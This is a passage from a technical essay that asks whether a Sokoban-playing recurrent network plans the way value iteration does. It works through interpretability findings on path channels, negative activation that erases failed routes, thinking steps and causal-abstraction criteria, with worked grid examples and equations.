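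The two procedures differ most clearly in how they treat a rejected push. Value iteration recomputes every Q-value at each backup, so a push that loses at one backup can win at the next if its estimate is then higher. In the inhibition example, "right" ends at 0 while "down" stays at 1. A modest improvement in its prospects would not reactivate "right", which would need a steady input of more than 0.4, over three times the 0.12 that kept it level with "down" at the start.

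The network can still recover a rejected direction, because the picture enters the gates again at every tick. If "down" fell to 0 in the example, "right" would climb back through 0.12, 0.26 and 0.44 and reach 1 at the sixth update. But something first has to bring "down" below the level at which it suppresses "right".

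## Removing bad plans: negative activation and low values

If the winning direction at a square leads to a dead end, the plan contains a route that cannot work, and inhibition keeps the alternatives suppressed. The network therefore needs a way to erase part of its plan. Value iteration has no such step because it stores values instead of a route. A dead end just has a low value, so taking the maximum excludes it.

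Some dead ends have much lower values than others. If the agent pushes the last box into a corner, it can earn no more reward, but the step penalties continue. With the training penalty of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.97, the position has a value of −0.1/(1 − 0.97), or about −3.3, if the level never ends. By comparison, a box seven pushes from its target has a value of about 8.5. A wrong turn that the agent can undo lowers the value much less, because it only adds extra moves. In both cases, the next backup compares the available pushes and selects one with a higher value.

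### A blocked corner on the 3×3 grid

Put a wall on C, the top-right corner of the small grid, and keep the box on A and the target on I. A push into the wall leaves the box where it is and still costs 0.1. One of the six shortest routes went through C, and the other five remain. At B, the top-middle square, the Q-values are:

| Push from B | Without the wall | With the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.7 | 0.6 |
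| Down | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Up | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Left | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The largest number is 0.7 in both columns, so B keeps its value and the box's square stays at 0.6. If the wall appeared after the estimates had settled, one backup would change two Q-values ("right" at B and "up" at F) but not the value of any remaining square, because the maximum already took the other routes into account.

The finished plan in path channels had "right" active at A and B and "down" active at C and F. With the wall in place, "right" at B and "down" at C represent impossible pushes. On such a small board, the real network would probably never activate them, because the encoder detects the wall in the first image and the stopping signals act immediately. But Bush and colleagues built levels in which walls appear and disappear during play, and they give examples of their agent still forming plans there.

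Suppose "right" at B is already at full strength when the wall appears. The update is the same as in the inhibition example, with the original weights, except that the wall subtracts an additional 1 from "right" at each update.

| Update | "Right" at B | "Down" at B | Value of B in value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.7 |
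| 3 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.7 |

At the second update B has no direction, and the route from A is broken. "Down" can then grow and join the pushes at E and F that lead to the target. The final plan is as short as the old one, but it could form only after the network deleted "right" at B.

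The example clips activations at zero, but real activations can be negative. If "right" at B became negative, the backward extension kernel would carry the negative number to "right" at A, even though pushing right from A is still good. Value iteration doesn't have this side effect, because a bad push from B can't lower the value of A as long as some other push from B is good.

### The backtrack level

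Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network removes a failed route on a 20×20 level they call the backtrack level. The failed part of the plan starts at the target and grows upward through a "down" channel. At the fork, marked D1, straight extension beats the turn, so the plan continues upward instead of turning left.

The path goes up from D1 to D2, where it hits a wall, then continues in a "right" channel until it hits a second wall at D3. This branch doesn't connect to the box, so the network has extended a route that no box will use.

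At the wall squares near D3, the $o$ gate and the activation of the "right" channel both become strongly negative. The channel's forward extension kernel then carries the negative activation from D3 back towards D2. This weakens the "down" activation that had been strongest at D1, and the alternative path of "right" pushes into the junction becomes active. This path grows until it meets the part of the plan that started at the box, completing the route.

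Each set of kernels can erase paths that the other extended. Here, backward extension had lengthened the path from the target towards D3, so the forward kernel carries the negative activation back towards the target. If a path grows forward from a box and hits a wall, the backward kernel carries the negative activation back towards the box.

A negative activation that reaches both gates, $i$ and $o$, through positive weights comes out positive, so the erasing signal would reverse after one square unless one gate kept its sign. The researchers say that both gates help to extend plans but that it is the $o$ gate that turns strongly negative at walls. The signal would then stay negative if other inputs held $i$ above zero.

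The removal also has to stop at D1, because the failed route and the successful one share the stretch from the target to D1. The researchers write that the negative activation weakens "down" at D1. The target's end of the path probably keeps supplying enough positive activation to preserve the shared stretch.

To check the mechanism, they replaced the negative activations at the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values. The failed branch then survived, and the network joined the two ends of its plan with a line of "right" pushes straight through the wall. The negative sign at the wall therefore matters for removing the branch on this level. But the edit also put a positive activation on the wall, which the kernels could extend. Setting the wall squares to zero would have separated this effect from that of removing the negative signal.

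### The test on 512 levels

One level could be a special case, so the researchers repeated the intervention on 512 levels. They collected moments when a square on a plan lost more than half of its activation in a single step, after a neighbouring square had negative activation in the path channel. They then made the neighbour's activation positive, as before, and counted the intervention as a success if the square on the plan no longer lost activation.

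| Channels | Success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1% | ±5.0 |
| Short-term | 48.9% | ±3.3 |

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the other roles of negative activation. In long-term channels, the network removes pushes mostly by backtracking. In short-term channels, negative activation is also involved in the competition between directions and in heuristics that keep boxes out of dead ends. Changing the sign of the activation at a neighbouring square will not restore a plan weakened for one of these reasons. They expect filtering out such cases to raise the short-term figure.

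The explanation is reasonable, and their list of long-term channels includes the "right" channel in the backtrack level. But they report no filtered result, so the explanation remains a prediction. Other causes could also lower the short-term figure. The network removes a push from its plan once the agent has made it, which mostly affects pushes due soon. One of the main short-term "down" channels marks a push with a negative number, and the description of the test mentions no correction for this.

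If the margins of error are ordinary ones for a proportion, they correspond to about 200 cases in long-term channels and about 900 in short-term ones. The intervention would then have worked in slightly more than half of all cases. This is good evidence that negative activation removes plans in long-term channels, but much weaker evidence that it accounts for most removals.

The success criterion also covers only one square at one step, so it doesn't show how often a blocked removal leaves a whole false route in place or makes the network fail the level. The researchers chose only moments that already fitted the pattern, a negative neighbour followed by a sharp drop, so the test doesn't measure how often a plan survives next to a negative square without any intervention.

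### Walls in convolutional value iteration

Value iteration networks are also known to produce plans that run through walls. Exact value iteration takes the maximum only over the moves possible in a given state. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that the convolutional version takes it over every move at every position, because its transition probabilities are the same everywhere.

Tamar and colleagues argued that the planning problem inside their network need not have the true rewards and moves, as long as its best plan avoids obstacles and reaches the goal. A negative reward near obstacles can achieve that, but only if it is large enough. Suppose a wall one square thick crosses the board, and the way around it takes 12 extra moves, each with a penalty of 0.1. If the penalty for entering a wall square is 1, the backup gives a higher value to the path through the wall, because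 1 is less than 1.2. The wall penalty has to exceed the total move penalty for the longest detour that any board requires.

Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, measured how well such penalties work. They trained a value iteration network on about 4,000 mazes and found that in 24.6% of positions, it scored at least one move into a wall as high as or higher than a valid move. The agent also sometimes got stuck at false peaks in the value map, where no neighbouring position had a higher value.

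A position fails the check if any valid move scores below a collision, even if its best move is valid, so the 24.6% isn't the share of positions where the agent would hit a wall. On the 3×3 grid with the blocked corner, exact value iteration fails the check at B, where "right" into the wall scores 0.6 and "left" scores 0.5. This happens because the example treats a collision as a wasted move. A collision is much worse for a robot, and Ishida and Henriques wanted a planner that rules it out.

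Their solution was to predict from the map whether each action is available at each position. Leaving out an extra action that ends the task, their update is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \hat{A}(s,a) \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s'-s \mid a)\, V(s').$$

$\hat{A}$ is the predicted availability, between 0 and 1, and $\hat{P}$ is a learned movement kernel that is the same everywhere. If $\hat{A}$ is close to 0, almost no value crosses the wall, however high the value on the other side, and the reward term $R$ consists mostly of a learned reward for failure. The share of positions that failed the check dropped to 1.6%. *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* (2021) instead gives the kernel different transition probabilities in each state, and describes this as completely consistent with the Bellman equation.

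The Sokoban network resembles both the original design and the repaired one. Its stopping signals are added to a sum in the $o$ gate, much like a penalty, so a strong enough plan could outweigh them. But the gate then multiplies the rest of the update, much like $\hat{A}$, so a gate at zero blocks it completely. Making the wall activation positive in the backtrack level had the same effect as a penalty that is too small.

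Sokoban also has pushes that are impossible because of where the agent would have to stand. A box against the top wall can be pushed left or right but never down. In *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, Ishida (2024) points out that the reward map of a value iteration network cannot penalise a transition between two squares, only one of the squares. A penalty on the top row would therefore discourage the possible pushes as well as the impossible one, unless the kernel for "down" also learned to take the square above into account. Path channels are separate for each direction, so a filter can lower "down" below a wall without lowering "right". The heuristics against dead ends may work like this, but the researchers have not traced them.

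### Is negative activation a negative value?

The case for likening negative activation to low values is that the two spread in similar ways. Negative activation starts at obstacles, travels through the same kernels as positive activation, and weakens an option until an alternative becomes stronger. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to game-tree search, in which a bad outcome deep in the tree lowers the estimate for the moves that lead there. They add that the network's process is more complicated, because activation travels both forward and backward along a path.

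The value of a push depends only on what can happen after it, so the Bellman backup carries information only from later squares to earlier ones. In the backtrack level, the negative activation spread from earlier squares to later ones. The failed route starts near D3, goes on to D2 and then comes down through D1. The negative activation began at D3 and weakened the later pushes.

Those later pushes also had high values, because a box on the column between D2 and D1 could go down to D1 and on to the target. Value iteration would therefore keep them whether or not there was a wall at D3. The network erased them because they were not linked to this particular box and so were not part of a route it could complete, which means that in this case it was abandoning a plan rather than correcting a value estimate.

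A defender of the value reading could answer that one kind of value measures how much reward follows from a square, and another measures how easily the box can reach it. The same kind of local update can compute the second by starting at the box, and a wall at D3 would then rightly count against the squares beyond it. This answer explains the direction of travel, but it changes what "value" means, since an activation would then mix the reward ahead with the ease of getting there.

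With either kind of value, value iteration would base the value of a square with one bad neighbour and one good neighbour on the good one, as junctions did in FAR.AI's maze network. The Sokoban kernels add up their inputs, so a strongly negative branch can lower a square's activation even when a good branch supports it, by an amount that depends on the weights.

Bush and colleagues also showed that erasing a route by hand can redirect the agent. In their "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the fourth can take a short or a long route. On the squares of the short route, they added the vector that their probe associated with "never", meaning that no box will leave that square again. They also added the vector for the first push of the long route at the box's square. They edited each layer in turn, on 200 levels made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection, and counted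 how often the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Edited layer | Vectors from the trained probe | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent gave up a good route without any change to the board or the rewards. This fits the idea of a cancelled commitment, but lowering the Q-values along the short route by hand would make a value-based agent do the same. The researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single erasure would last. It might not, because the picture enters the gates again at every tick and could restart the short route. A wall avoids this problem because it is part of the picture and keeps supplying negative input.

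### Loops

Removal can fail if positive activation spreads too easily, as it did in the network steered by 1.4, whose plan got stuck in a loop. Taufeeque and colleagues do not analyse the loop further, but the mechanism suggests an explanation. Removal starts where a path runs into something. A path that closes on itself over open floor has no end, so there is no square where a wall could make the activation strongly negative. Each square in the loop activates the next, and the activation eventually returns to where it began. In the simple model of decay from earlier, a loop of 20 squares returns about 2% of the original activation in the unmodified network and about 72% with the kernels multiplied by 1.2. With a factor of 1.4, it returns about 16 times the original activation, until the gates cap it. Steering also strengthens negative activation, but that doesn't help if none enters the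 loop.

In value iteration, squares can also keep one another's values high without good reason. Suppose a new wall seals off an area in which every square had a value of 8. The best push from each square leads to another square worth 8, so each estimate is based on another outdated one. But every backup multiplies the estimates by 0.97 and subtracts 0.1, so they fall to zero after about 40 backups and settle at −3.3. Value iteration therefore corrects the error without having to find the loop. This correction depends on a discount factor below 1. With a factor of 1.15, the estimates in the sealed area would grow without limit, much as the loop did in the strongly steered network.

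## Where propagation starts and what it covers

After the network erases a failed route, it can grow a replacement from the box as well as from the target, whereas the Bellman backup only carries information back from the reward.

### Growth from both ends

Bush and colleagues built small levels by hand, with routes that are easy to tell apart, to watch the routes grow in both directions. They drew the box directions that their probes decoded from the activations after each tick or move.

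The paper gives five examples each of plans growing forward, backward and in several places at once. In one forward example, a route grows out of the bottom-right box until it meets a piece that has grown back from the top-right target. In a backward example, a route grows back from the lower-right target and reaches the lower-right box between the first and fifth ticks. In another level, routes grow backward from the two bottom targets during the same tick.

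The researchers picked these examples to illustrate patterns, so they don't show how often each kind of growth occurs. The probes also show only the most likely label for each square, so an arrow that appears at the third tick may come from an activation that was already there but too weak to change the label. The kernels are better evidence, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same forward and backward shapes in the four networks they trained from other starting weights.

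Only the forward growth of plans is evidence against value iteration. Bush and colleagues point out that standard planners do not usually extend several plans in parallel, because they expand one position at a time. This is true of tree search, but value iteration updates every state in each pass, so parallel extension does not rule it out.

Bush and colleagues also tested how the time needed for planning depends on distance. They built levels with a dead-end corridor that has a target on its entrance square, and a box and another target at its far end. A second box stands beside the entrance, and the agent starts next to it. Pushing this box onto the nearby target earns a point at once, but it seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The researchers gave the agent up to five thinking steps, which are moves at the start of a level during which the agent has to stand still while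 the network keeps computing. They used 80 levels for each corridor length:

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

(The paper's text gives the second length as 4 in one place, but the levels had the lengths shown here.) Every four extra squares required one more thinking step, or three ticks, so the information travelled at roughly 1.3 squares per tick. In the levels with the longest corridors, the pictures show the agent's planned path growing back from the box at the far end. Once the path reaches the entrance, the plan changes, and the agent pushes the nearby box out of the way instead of onto the target.

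The experiment is good evidence that the network plans step by step, but value iteration would also need more passes for a longer corridor, because each backup would spread the value of the reward at the far end only one square closer to the entrance.

### Counting the passes

On the 3×3 grid, value iteration needed four backups to give the box's square its correct value, while the kernels completed a route after one update. Much of this gap comes from the encoder, which had already supplied the first push, next to the box, and the last push, next to the target. The kernels only had to add the two middle pushes, which they did by extending the plan one push from each end.

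For a fairer comparison, we can give a one-sided method the same head start at the target. It then has three pushes left to find and needs three updates. On longer routes, if each end grows by one square per update, the counts are:

| Pushes in the route | Backups from zero | Updates from the target only, after the encoder | Updates from both ends, after the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
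| 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 13 | 13 | 12 | 6 |

Working from both ends therefore roughly halves the number of updates on long routes. Each update still takes the same amount of computation, because a convolution covers the whole board. The saving matters because the network has only three ticks before each move, and a wrong push early in a level can be impossible to undo.

Value iteration needs more passes than the network, but it computes a value for every square where the box could be, whereas the network plans one route for one box.

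A Bellman-style update can also run forward from the box, giving each square the number of pushes needed to bring the box there. Adding the number of pushes from that square to the target gives the length of the shortest route through the square. On the open 3×3 grid this sum is 4 at all nine squares, because each lies on some shortest route. A value calculation can therefore work from both ends, but this method keeps two separate maps. The network keeps its forward and backward pieces in the same channels, so you can't tell from an activation alone whether it came from the box or the target.

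One of the combined path channels may come closer to a map of values. In their informal notes on the channels, Taufeeque and colleagues describe it as having a positive field around the target, but they do not report how far the field reaches or whether it weakens with distance.

### Whole boards and single squares

The 38 million states of exact value iteration are the possible arrangements of the agent and four identical boxes on an open 8×8 area. The boxes alone have

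$$\binom{64}{4} = 635{,}376$$

possible placements, and the agent can stand on any of the remaining 60 squares. With four possible moves in each state, one pass would calculate about 152 million Q-values. Walls reduce the number considerably. An area with 30 floor squares has about 710,000 states, although many of them are positions that the agent could never reach from the start.

The network plans box by box over squares. Its hidden state has 96 numbers per square, or 9,600 for the 10×10 board, which is too few to store a value for each arrangement of the board.

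Results on some levels unlike those in training support this description. Bush and colleagues gave their network levels with no agent, and it still formed routes from boxes to targets. Exact value iteration assigns no value to such a board, because every state includes the agent's position. In some of these levels, the network formed a plan and then lost it after many moves, which the researchers could not explain.

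The network also forms plans in levels with five or six boxes, although it trained only on levels with four. An open 8×8 area allows 38 million arrangements with four boxes and about 4.3 billion with six. A table of values for four boxes could not be used for six, but kernels that extend a path from one box work equally well for any number of boxes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran their network on puzzles from public collections, with a probe in place of its usual output. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fit the original board size, and 64 of 484 that were longer than 10 squares in both dimensions. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels.

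Bush and colleagues found far fewer mistakes in their network's planned box routes than in its planned agent routes, where most of the mistakes were in the walks between pushes. They suspected that the network first connects boxes to targets and then adds the agent's moves where it needs them. Taufeeque and colleagues later found more direct evidence for this order in kernels that copy box paths into agent channels.

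The network's plan for a box can also depend on the other boxes and on where the agent can walk. In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, the first plan took a box up through a corridor, but the agent could not get below the box to push it. In another, a short route would have blocked a corridor and cut the agent off from another box and its target. In both levels, the network switched to a longer route within a few ticks or moves. A grid of values based only on the box's position would keep the short route in both. The plan extension kernels do not explain these changes either, because they contain no information about where the agent can walk.

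Treating boxes separately can also fail. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes onto the same target. They compare it to Sussman's anomaly, a planning problem from the 1970s in which a planner that handles its goals one at a time has to undo one goal to reach another. By contrast, an agent that follows the exact values from value iteration always solves a solvable level, because even a very long solution has a higher value than moving around forever.

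### Two directions at one square

A single map of values cannot represent two pushes that are due at the same square at different times. There are three ways to fix this within value iteration. The first is to keep a separate map for each box, which lets the boxes have different best pushes at the same square but does not represent which box goes first. The second is to add time to the state. One box on 64 squares with a limit of 50 moves then has 3,200 states, and each square has separate values at move 5 and move 15. The third is to include the other boxes' positions in the state, as the exact version does.

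In Sokoban, a single box may have to cross the same square twice. If the agent can't reach the side of the box it needs to push from, it may have to push the box past the square where it should turn, walk around it and push it back. A shortest route planned for the box alone never repeats a square, because cutting out the loop would save pushes. Exact value iteration handles the second visit without special treatment, because the agent is in a different position than on the first.

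The network's long-term channels are a more compact substitute for adding time to the state. They divide the future into two broad periods, so they can represent a later push without recording exactly when it will happen. If the network planned three pushes in different directions from one square, the two periods alone would not be enough to record their order. The probes that Bush and colleagues used could not have detected a second push from the same square, because their labels give only the next direction in which a box leaves each square.

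### A guarantee that value iteration has

Value iteration converges from any starting guess when the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, because each backup shrinks the largest possible error. Let $V^*$ be the true values, which a backup leaves unchanged. Then

$$\max_s |V_{n+1}(s) - V^*(s)| \le \gamma \max_s |V_n(s) - V^*(s)|.$$

A backup of the estimates and a backup of the true values use the same immediate rewards, so the rewards cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The error in each Q-value is therefore the error at the next state, multiplied by $\gamma$. Taking the largest of the four Q-values cannot produce an error bigger than the largest of their four errors.

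There is therefore only one correct set of values. If there were two, a backup would leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible. With the network's training discount of 0.97, the bound on the error halves about every 23 backups and falls to 1% of its original size after 152. The actual error often disappears much sooner. On the 3×3 grid, the values were exact after four backups, even though that example had no discount and so the bound did not guarantee that the error would shrink.

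Value iteration also has a test for when to stop. If no value changes by more than $\delta$ in a pass, every new value is correct to within $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or about $32\delta$ here. For example, if the largest change is 0.001, every value is within about 0.03 of its true value.

Nobody has proved anything similar for the network. Its gates keep the activations within a fixed range, but the activations can still oscillate or settle at different values within it. The longer-path experiment showed that the route the network keeps can depend on its starting state.

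Bush and colleagues removed a wall square during play, which opened a shorter route for one of the boxes. The network's plan switched to the new route in three of their five examples but not in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. In all five examples where they added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed.

The mechanisms described by Taufeeque and colleagues could explain this difference, though neither group draws the connection. A new wall adds negative activation to the route it blocks, which removes the route. Removing a wall adds no negative activation to the old route, which stays active and suppresses competing routes. Value iteration has no such asymmetry, because running more backups after either change would move the values towards the correct ones for the new board.

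### What extra computation buys

More ticks generally improve the network's plan. Bush and colleagues gave their network five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of 1,000 levels. After each tick, they compared the directions in the plan with what the agent and boxes later did. They scored the match with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five labels so that the many squares labelled "never" don't dominate the result. The score rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers, for both box and agent directions.

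This measures how well the early plan predicts what the agent will do, which is not quite the same as how good the plan is, so a network that committed to a bad plan and stuck to it would also score well. Another of their results links the plan more closely to success. They saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training, and tested how many more medium levels each copy solved when given five thinking steps. Copies from which the probes could read a more accurate plan gained more from the extra steps.

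Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that six thinking steps raised the FAR.AI network's success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, while the 2025 paper gives the same figure for ten steps. The success rate falls slightly beyond 16 steps. The extra time seems to prevent early mistakes. On levels that the network solved only with the six steps, it placed its first box about four moves too early without them. In one such level, the agent without thinking steps blocked one box by pushing another towards its target, but with them it made the pushes in an order that worked.

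Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions, but the number of steps had little relation to the number of positions that A* examined before finding a solution. This fits any process that passes information along a route, including value iteration, better than one that tries positions one by one.

The agent also takes extra time without being forced to, by walking in circles. Taufeeque and colleagues compared moves within these cycles to moves at the same point in other levels. On hard levels they found:

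| | In cycles | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plan at the start (F1) | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Improvement in F1 per move | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per move | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent tends to circle when its plan is still poor. Forcing it to think for six steps removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five moves of a level. When the researchers replaced cycles with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made the same moves as before for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels. They also trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, the agent stood still more often, but the total number of moves spent circling and standing still stayed about the same.

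The researchers found no sign that the network tracks whether it is in a cycle. A probe trained to detect cycles reached an F1 of only 31%, against 12.8% for always answering yes. The cycles might still look like the stopping rule of value iteration, since the agent waits while its plan is changing quickly.

Extra computation can also do harm. The network solves one level from the public collections with up to 16 thinking steps but not with 32 or more. Two others require at least 32 and 128 steps, respectively. In one medium-difficulty level, the agent took a longer solution with six thinking steps than with none. In value iteration, the largest error cannot grow from one pass to the next, but an agent that acts before the values converge can still make a worse choice after an extra pass.

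Taufeeque and colleagues leave unexplained two behaviours that also bear on the comparison. The agent switches between boxes in mid-plan, which shortens its walk. Exact value iteration would produce these switches automatically, because the value of a position includes the walking that remains. The network is also sensitive to small, irrelevant changes in the level, possibly because it has several stable outcomes. If two competing routes are close to balanced, a tiny difference in the input can determine which one suppresses the other. The researchers have not tested this explanation.

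### The objection from per-box value iteration

A defender of the value reading could call the comparison with 38 million states unfair, because people routinely simplify the state when planning in large problems. Planning for one box at a time is a common simplification in Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues used it when they calculated optimal solutions with A*. They estimated how far a position was from being solved by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls and the other boxes. Value iteration would calculate each of those distances for a single box on an empty board if every push lost one point. If this still counts as value iteration on a smaller problem, then planning over squares doesn't show that the network uses a different algorithm.

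This is mostly right. The network's success with extra boxes also fits the simplification, because a single map of distances to the nearest target works for any number of boxes. The network goes beyond such a map when it separates early pushes from late ones or accounts for where the agent can go, but value iteration can do the same with a richer state. The state space is too large for the network to be running exact value iteration, though nobody has claimed that it does.

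The forward extension is harder to reconcile with value iteration. Adding a second update that starts from the box would turn value iteration into a different procedure, and the network would still have to merge the two halves into one route. Forward extension also lets the network connect a long route in about half as many updates, an advantage that the simplification alone does not provide.

Unlike value iteration, the network has no guarantee of converging, but this matters less in Sokoban because the guarantee covers only a simplified game. On a grid of box positions, value iteration converges to the exact values of that game, and following them may mean choosing a push that the agent cannot make. With only nine or ten backups, it may also stop before the reward has reached the box. Still, more backups always bring value iteration closer to the same values, whatever its starting estimates,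 whereas the network has solved a level after 16 thinking steps and failed it after 32.

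## What would show a shared algorithm

After each comparison so far, someone could still argue that another version of value iteration would fit the network better. To settle this, we have to say what a match would require before we look for one.

Write $h$ for the network's activations, $U$ for one tick and $B$ for one Bellman backup. If the two procedures share an algorithm, there should be a map $\varphi$ that turns activations into a table of values such that

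$$\varphi\big(U(h)\big) = B\big(\varphi(h)\big).$$

If the network and value iteration share an algorithm, running a tick and then reading off the values should give the same numbers as reading off the values and then applying a backup. A tick has three layers, so it could correspond to three backups instead of one, as long as every tick corresponds to the same number of backups.

The condition applies to wrong estimates as well as right ones. After two backups on the open 3×3 grid, the estimates for the squares one, two, three and four moves from the target were 0.9, 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. If the map gives these values for the network's current activations, it must give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and −0.3 after the network's next update. A network that reached the correct final values in some other way would not meet the condition.

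The match must also hold when someone edits the network's activations. If an edit makes the map read 0.5 at a square instead of 0.8, the next ticks should proceed as value iteration would after the same change to its table. Squares whose best push leads there would lose value, the others would keep theirs, and the edit would soon disappear as updates from neighbouring squares restored the old number. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced the term "causal abstraction" in 2021 for this kind of relation between a network and a simpler algorithm.

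The map from activations to values has to be simple. A complicated map could extract the positions of walls, boxes and targets from the activations, solve the level and output the true values. It would meet the first condition perfectly, because a backup leaves the true values unchanged, but it would not be evidence about the network's algorithm. Rewriting a route in the path channels would expose such a map, because this changes what the agent does but not the positions the map uses. A fair test would use the same weighted sum of channels at every square, fitted on some levels and checked on others.

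The longer-path experiment is evidence against a match of this kind. Once the network's activations have settled, a tick no longer changes them, so the map must give the one table of values that a backup leaves unchanged. But the network kept a different route from each of the two starting states. The map would have to give identical values for both outcomes, so the values couldn't explain which route the network kept. This argument assumes that the activations had stopped changing, and it rests on one level.

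### Why local, repeated updates prove little

The DRC design fixes the 3×3 kernels and the repeated ticks before training, so even a network with random weights has both, though it does not plan. Blurring a photograph many times and running Conway's Game of Life also repeatedly update each pixel or cell from its neighbours.

Message passing on a graph is very common, even among planning methods. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (Deac, Veličković and colleagues) describes value iteration as a case of it. Each node collects a message from every neighbour, combines the messages with an operation such as a sum or a maximum, and updates its state. The messages, the operation and the update together determine the algorithm.

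Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) made a similar point about the value iteration network in *Gated Path Planning Networks*. They rewrote its update as that of an ordinary recurrent network with four unusual features: it keeps essentially one number per square, its weights are sparse, its kernels are limited to 3×3, and it takes a maximum over channels where other networks apply a squashing function. The Sokoban network also has small kernels. Only its other details could show whether it runs value iteration or one of several other algorithms with the same local form.

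### Breadth-first search with stored directions

In one simple rival, each square stores the direction in which a box should leave it, or nothing. At each update, an empty square $s$ looks for a neighbour that already has a direction:

$$D(s) \leftarrow d \quad \text{if } D(s) \text{ is empty and the square one step in direction } d \text{ is filled.}$$

The target starts out filled, and the filled area spreads outward until it reaches the box. Following the stored directions then gives a shortest route. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017) presents value iteration as a generalisation of Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes by always extending the shortest one found so far. When all steps are the same length, Dijkstra's algorithm explores in the same order as breadth-first search.

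This procedure has no step penalty in its stored states and picks whichever route arrives first, as the network usually does. But it predicts equal weights for straight continuations and turns, since a filled neighbour counts the same whatever direction it holds, while the network's linear kernels are stronger than its turn kernels. The procedure also never erases anything, because a direction that leads back to the target stays correct even if no box uses it, whereas the network does prune.

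### The Bellman equation without a maximum

The best case for a deep resemblance comes from a special class of planning problems, described in Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*. In these problems, the agent directly chooses its probabilities of moving between states. By default, it moves at random, going from state $s$ to $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s)$. It can change these probabilities at each state, but it incurs a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between its chosen probabilities and the default ones. It also incurs a penalty $q(s)$ for being in state $s$.

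Let $v(s)$ be the lowest expected total cost from $s$, and define $z(s) = e^{-v(s)}$, which is large where the remaining cost is small. Todorov proved that the Bellman equation then becomes

$$z(s) = e^{-q(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s'|s)\, z(s').$$

The equation no longer contains a maximum over actions (or a minimum, when we count costs). Starting with $z = 1$ everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly always leads to the correct answer.

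On a grid, the sum is a convolution with a weight of one quarter on each neighbour. The update then multiplies the result by $e^{-q(s)}$, which depends on the square and can be close to zero at a wall. The Sokoban network also adds up neighbouring activations and multiplies the result by gates that depend on the picture, so its layers could compute this update much more easily than an exact maximum.

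The linear form can also find shortest paths. If every square except the target has the same cost $\rho$, then $v(s)/\rho$ approaches the length of the shortest path as $\rho$ grows. On the open 3×3 grid, six shortest routes of four moves lead from the box to the target, so for large $\rho$

$$z(\text{box}) \approx 6 \left(\frac{e^{-\rho}}{4}\right)^{4}, \qquad v(\text{box}) \approx 4\rho + 3.75.$$

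With $\rho = 40$, dividing by $\rho$ gives 4.09, which rounds down to the correct length, 4. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, used the same value of $\rho$ on a map of 190,914 internet routers. Rounding down gave every path length exactly, and the computation was about five times faster than a standard dynamic programming method.

To compare this with path channels, we can split $z(s)$ into one part for each direction $d$:

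$$z_d(s) \leftarrow e^{-q(s)}\, p \sum_{d'} z_{d'}(s+d).$$

Here $s+d$ is the neighbour in direction $d$. "Right" at a square now receives support from "right", "up" and "down" at the square to its right. The network's backward extension and backward turn kernels have their weights at these positions.

The size of the weights fits less well, because the formula gives straight continuations and turns the same weight. A defender could answer that each turn in Sokoban requires at least two extra moves from the agent. If each move multiplies $z$ by $w$, a turn should multiply it by a further $w^2$. With the 82% per square from the earlier decay model, turn kernels should be about two-thirds as strong as linear ones. Nobody has checked this ratio, but researchers could estimate it from the trained weights.

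The step cost is a more serious problem. In the linear form, every square multiplies the signal by a factor below 1, so this decay acts as the step cost. The network's activations also fade with distance, but with $w = 0.82$, a 7-square route would contribute about 3.3 times as much at the box as a 13-square route. Activations written in by hand could hide this difference for a while, but further updates would restore it, and the network kept the 13-square route.

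Negative activations could still be consistent with value iteration. The quantity $z$ can never fall below zero, but an activation might equal $z$ minus a constant. A strongly negative activation at a wall would then represent $z = 0$, and the kernels would pass low values to the wall's neighbours.

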